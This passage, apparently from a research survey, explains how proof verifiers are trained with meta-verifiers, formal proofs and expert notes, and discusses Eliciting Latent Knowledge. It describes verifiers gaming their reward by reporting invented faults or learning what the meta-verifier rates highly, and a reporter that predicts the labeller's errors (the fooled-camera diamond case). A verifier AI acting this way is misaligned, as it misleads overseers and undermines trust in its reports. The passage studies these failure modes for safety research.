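*LeanPRM* (2026) continues this line of work with proofs in ordinary language. It trains the verifier using Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so a formal proof replaces the answer key. Lean's check is reliable for the formal statement, but someone still has to translate the problem faithfully. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. No comparable formal language exists for most essays or judgements of harm.

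### Checking the faults that a verifier reports

Experts can also label proofs written in ordinary language, and the difficulty is then getting more use out of a limited number of labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2* starts with 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The verifier writes an analysis that ends with a score *s*′, and the reward for that score is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score.

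This reward has a hole. A verifier could correctly score a flawed proof at 0 while describing a flaw that isn't there, and it would still earn full marks. The team therefore had experts rate the analyses themselves and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward becomes

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

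Because the terms are multiplied, the right score with an invented fault now earns 0 if the meta-verifier rates the analysis at 0.

The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

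Both models then label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets a 1. The pipeline discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. The paper reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but gives no figures.

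Repeated analysis helps find faults that the verifier sometimes notices. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a fault, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. If the chance is zero, more analyses don't help. Neither does the meta-verifier, which in this procedure protects against false alarms by examining only reported faults. A fault that every analysis misses therefore leads to a label of 1.

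The system's results suggest that such misses were not common enough to seriously harm its performance. Human experts gave its proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These grades are better evidence than the rise in analysis quality, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

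Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built on this design at NVIDIA in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their supervised training data included about 236,000 examples of verification and 52,000 of meta-verification. When searching for a solution, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verifier judgements gave it full marks. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

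The system's own verifiers had put the total at about 32, as did a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards. The excess over the official score came entirely from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". It is a small but clear example of a mistake that more model judgements would not have caught.

Going back to experts is one way to catch such faults. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the meta-verifier compares each of the verifier's reports with an expert's notes on the same proof. It checks whether the report identifies the first fatal error and the smaller ones, and whether it includes false ones. The verifier now loses reward when it misses an error, but each training proof needs an expert's notes.

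### Predicting the labeller instead of the truth

All of these methods train a verifier to agree with a labeller, whether that is a majority vote, a contractor or a meta-verifier. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the underlying problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault that people can see into only through a camera. People train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the system knows, such as whether the diamond is still there, and use the camera to label its answers.

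Two different reporters would do well in this training. One translates the system's internal information about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the camera image. They give the same answers as long as the camera is accurate. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the first reports a theft and the second reports that the diamond is safe.

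If every training label is true, a verifier earns the same reward for predicting the truth as for predicting the labeller, so the labels don't determine which it learns. If the labels contain errors with a pattern, predicting the labeller earns more. Suppose a labeller approves 5 flawed proofs in every 100 because they are elegantly written. A verifier that judges every proof correctly agrees with 95 of the labels, while one that has learned to make the labeller's errors agrees with all 100. Random errors don't create this incentive, because nothing in the proof predicts them.

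The process reward models trained on sampled completions have already shown a similar problem, overlooking most wrong steps in solutions with right answers. This case is much milder than the vault example, because it doesn't show that any of the models detected an error and still scored the step as correct.

How often models would learn to predict the labeller is an open question. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, and they didn't claim that the worst case is typical. What makes a proof valid may be easier to learn than a labeller's mistakes. But the mistakes could well be easier to learn if the model is capable and the labeller has simple habits.

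The usual reply is that developers can vary the labels and test whether a verifier detects errors or only predicts its labellers' judgments. A good test uses cases where the truth is known from another source but the labeller would probably be wrong, such as planted faults that experts tend to miss. A verifier that only predicts the experts' judgments will miss them too. CriticGPT helped find hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, so it did more than repeat their first impressions. However, people could recognise those errors once a critique had pointed them out, so the result provides little evidence about errors that people can't recognise at all.

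Labels from varied sources help because different labellers make different mistakes, so a label they agree on is more likely to be correct. If three labellers each misjudge 10% of proofs independently, all three are wrong about the same proof only 0.1% of the time. If they share a blind spot that covers 5% of proofs, they are all wrong at least 5% of the time. Language models seem closer to the second case. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes. Labels from experts, formal proofs and planted faults should share fewer mistakes than labels from nine models.

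These checks are hardest to build for the safety critic that Motwani and colleagues have in mind. A developer can plant known kinds of security hole and measure how many the critic finds. But the developer can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, and has no labeller to ask about it.
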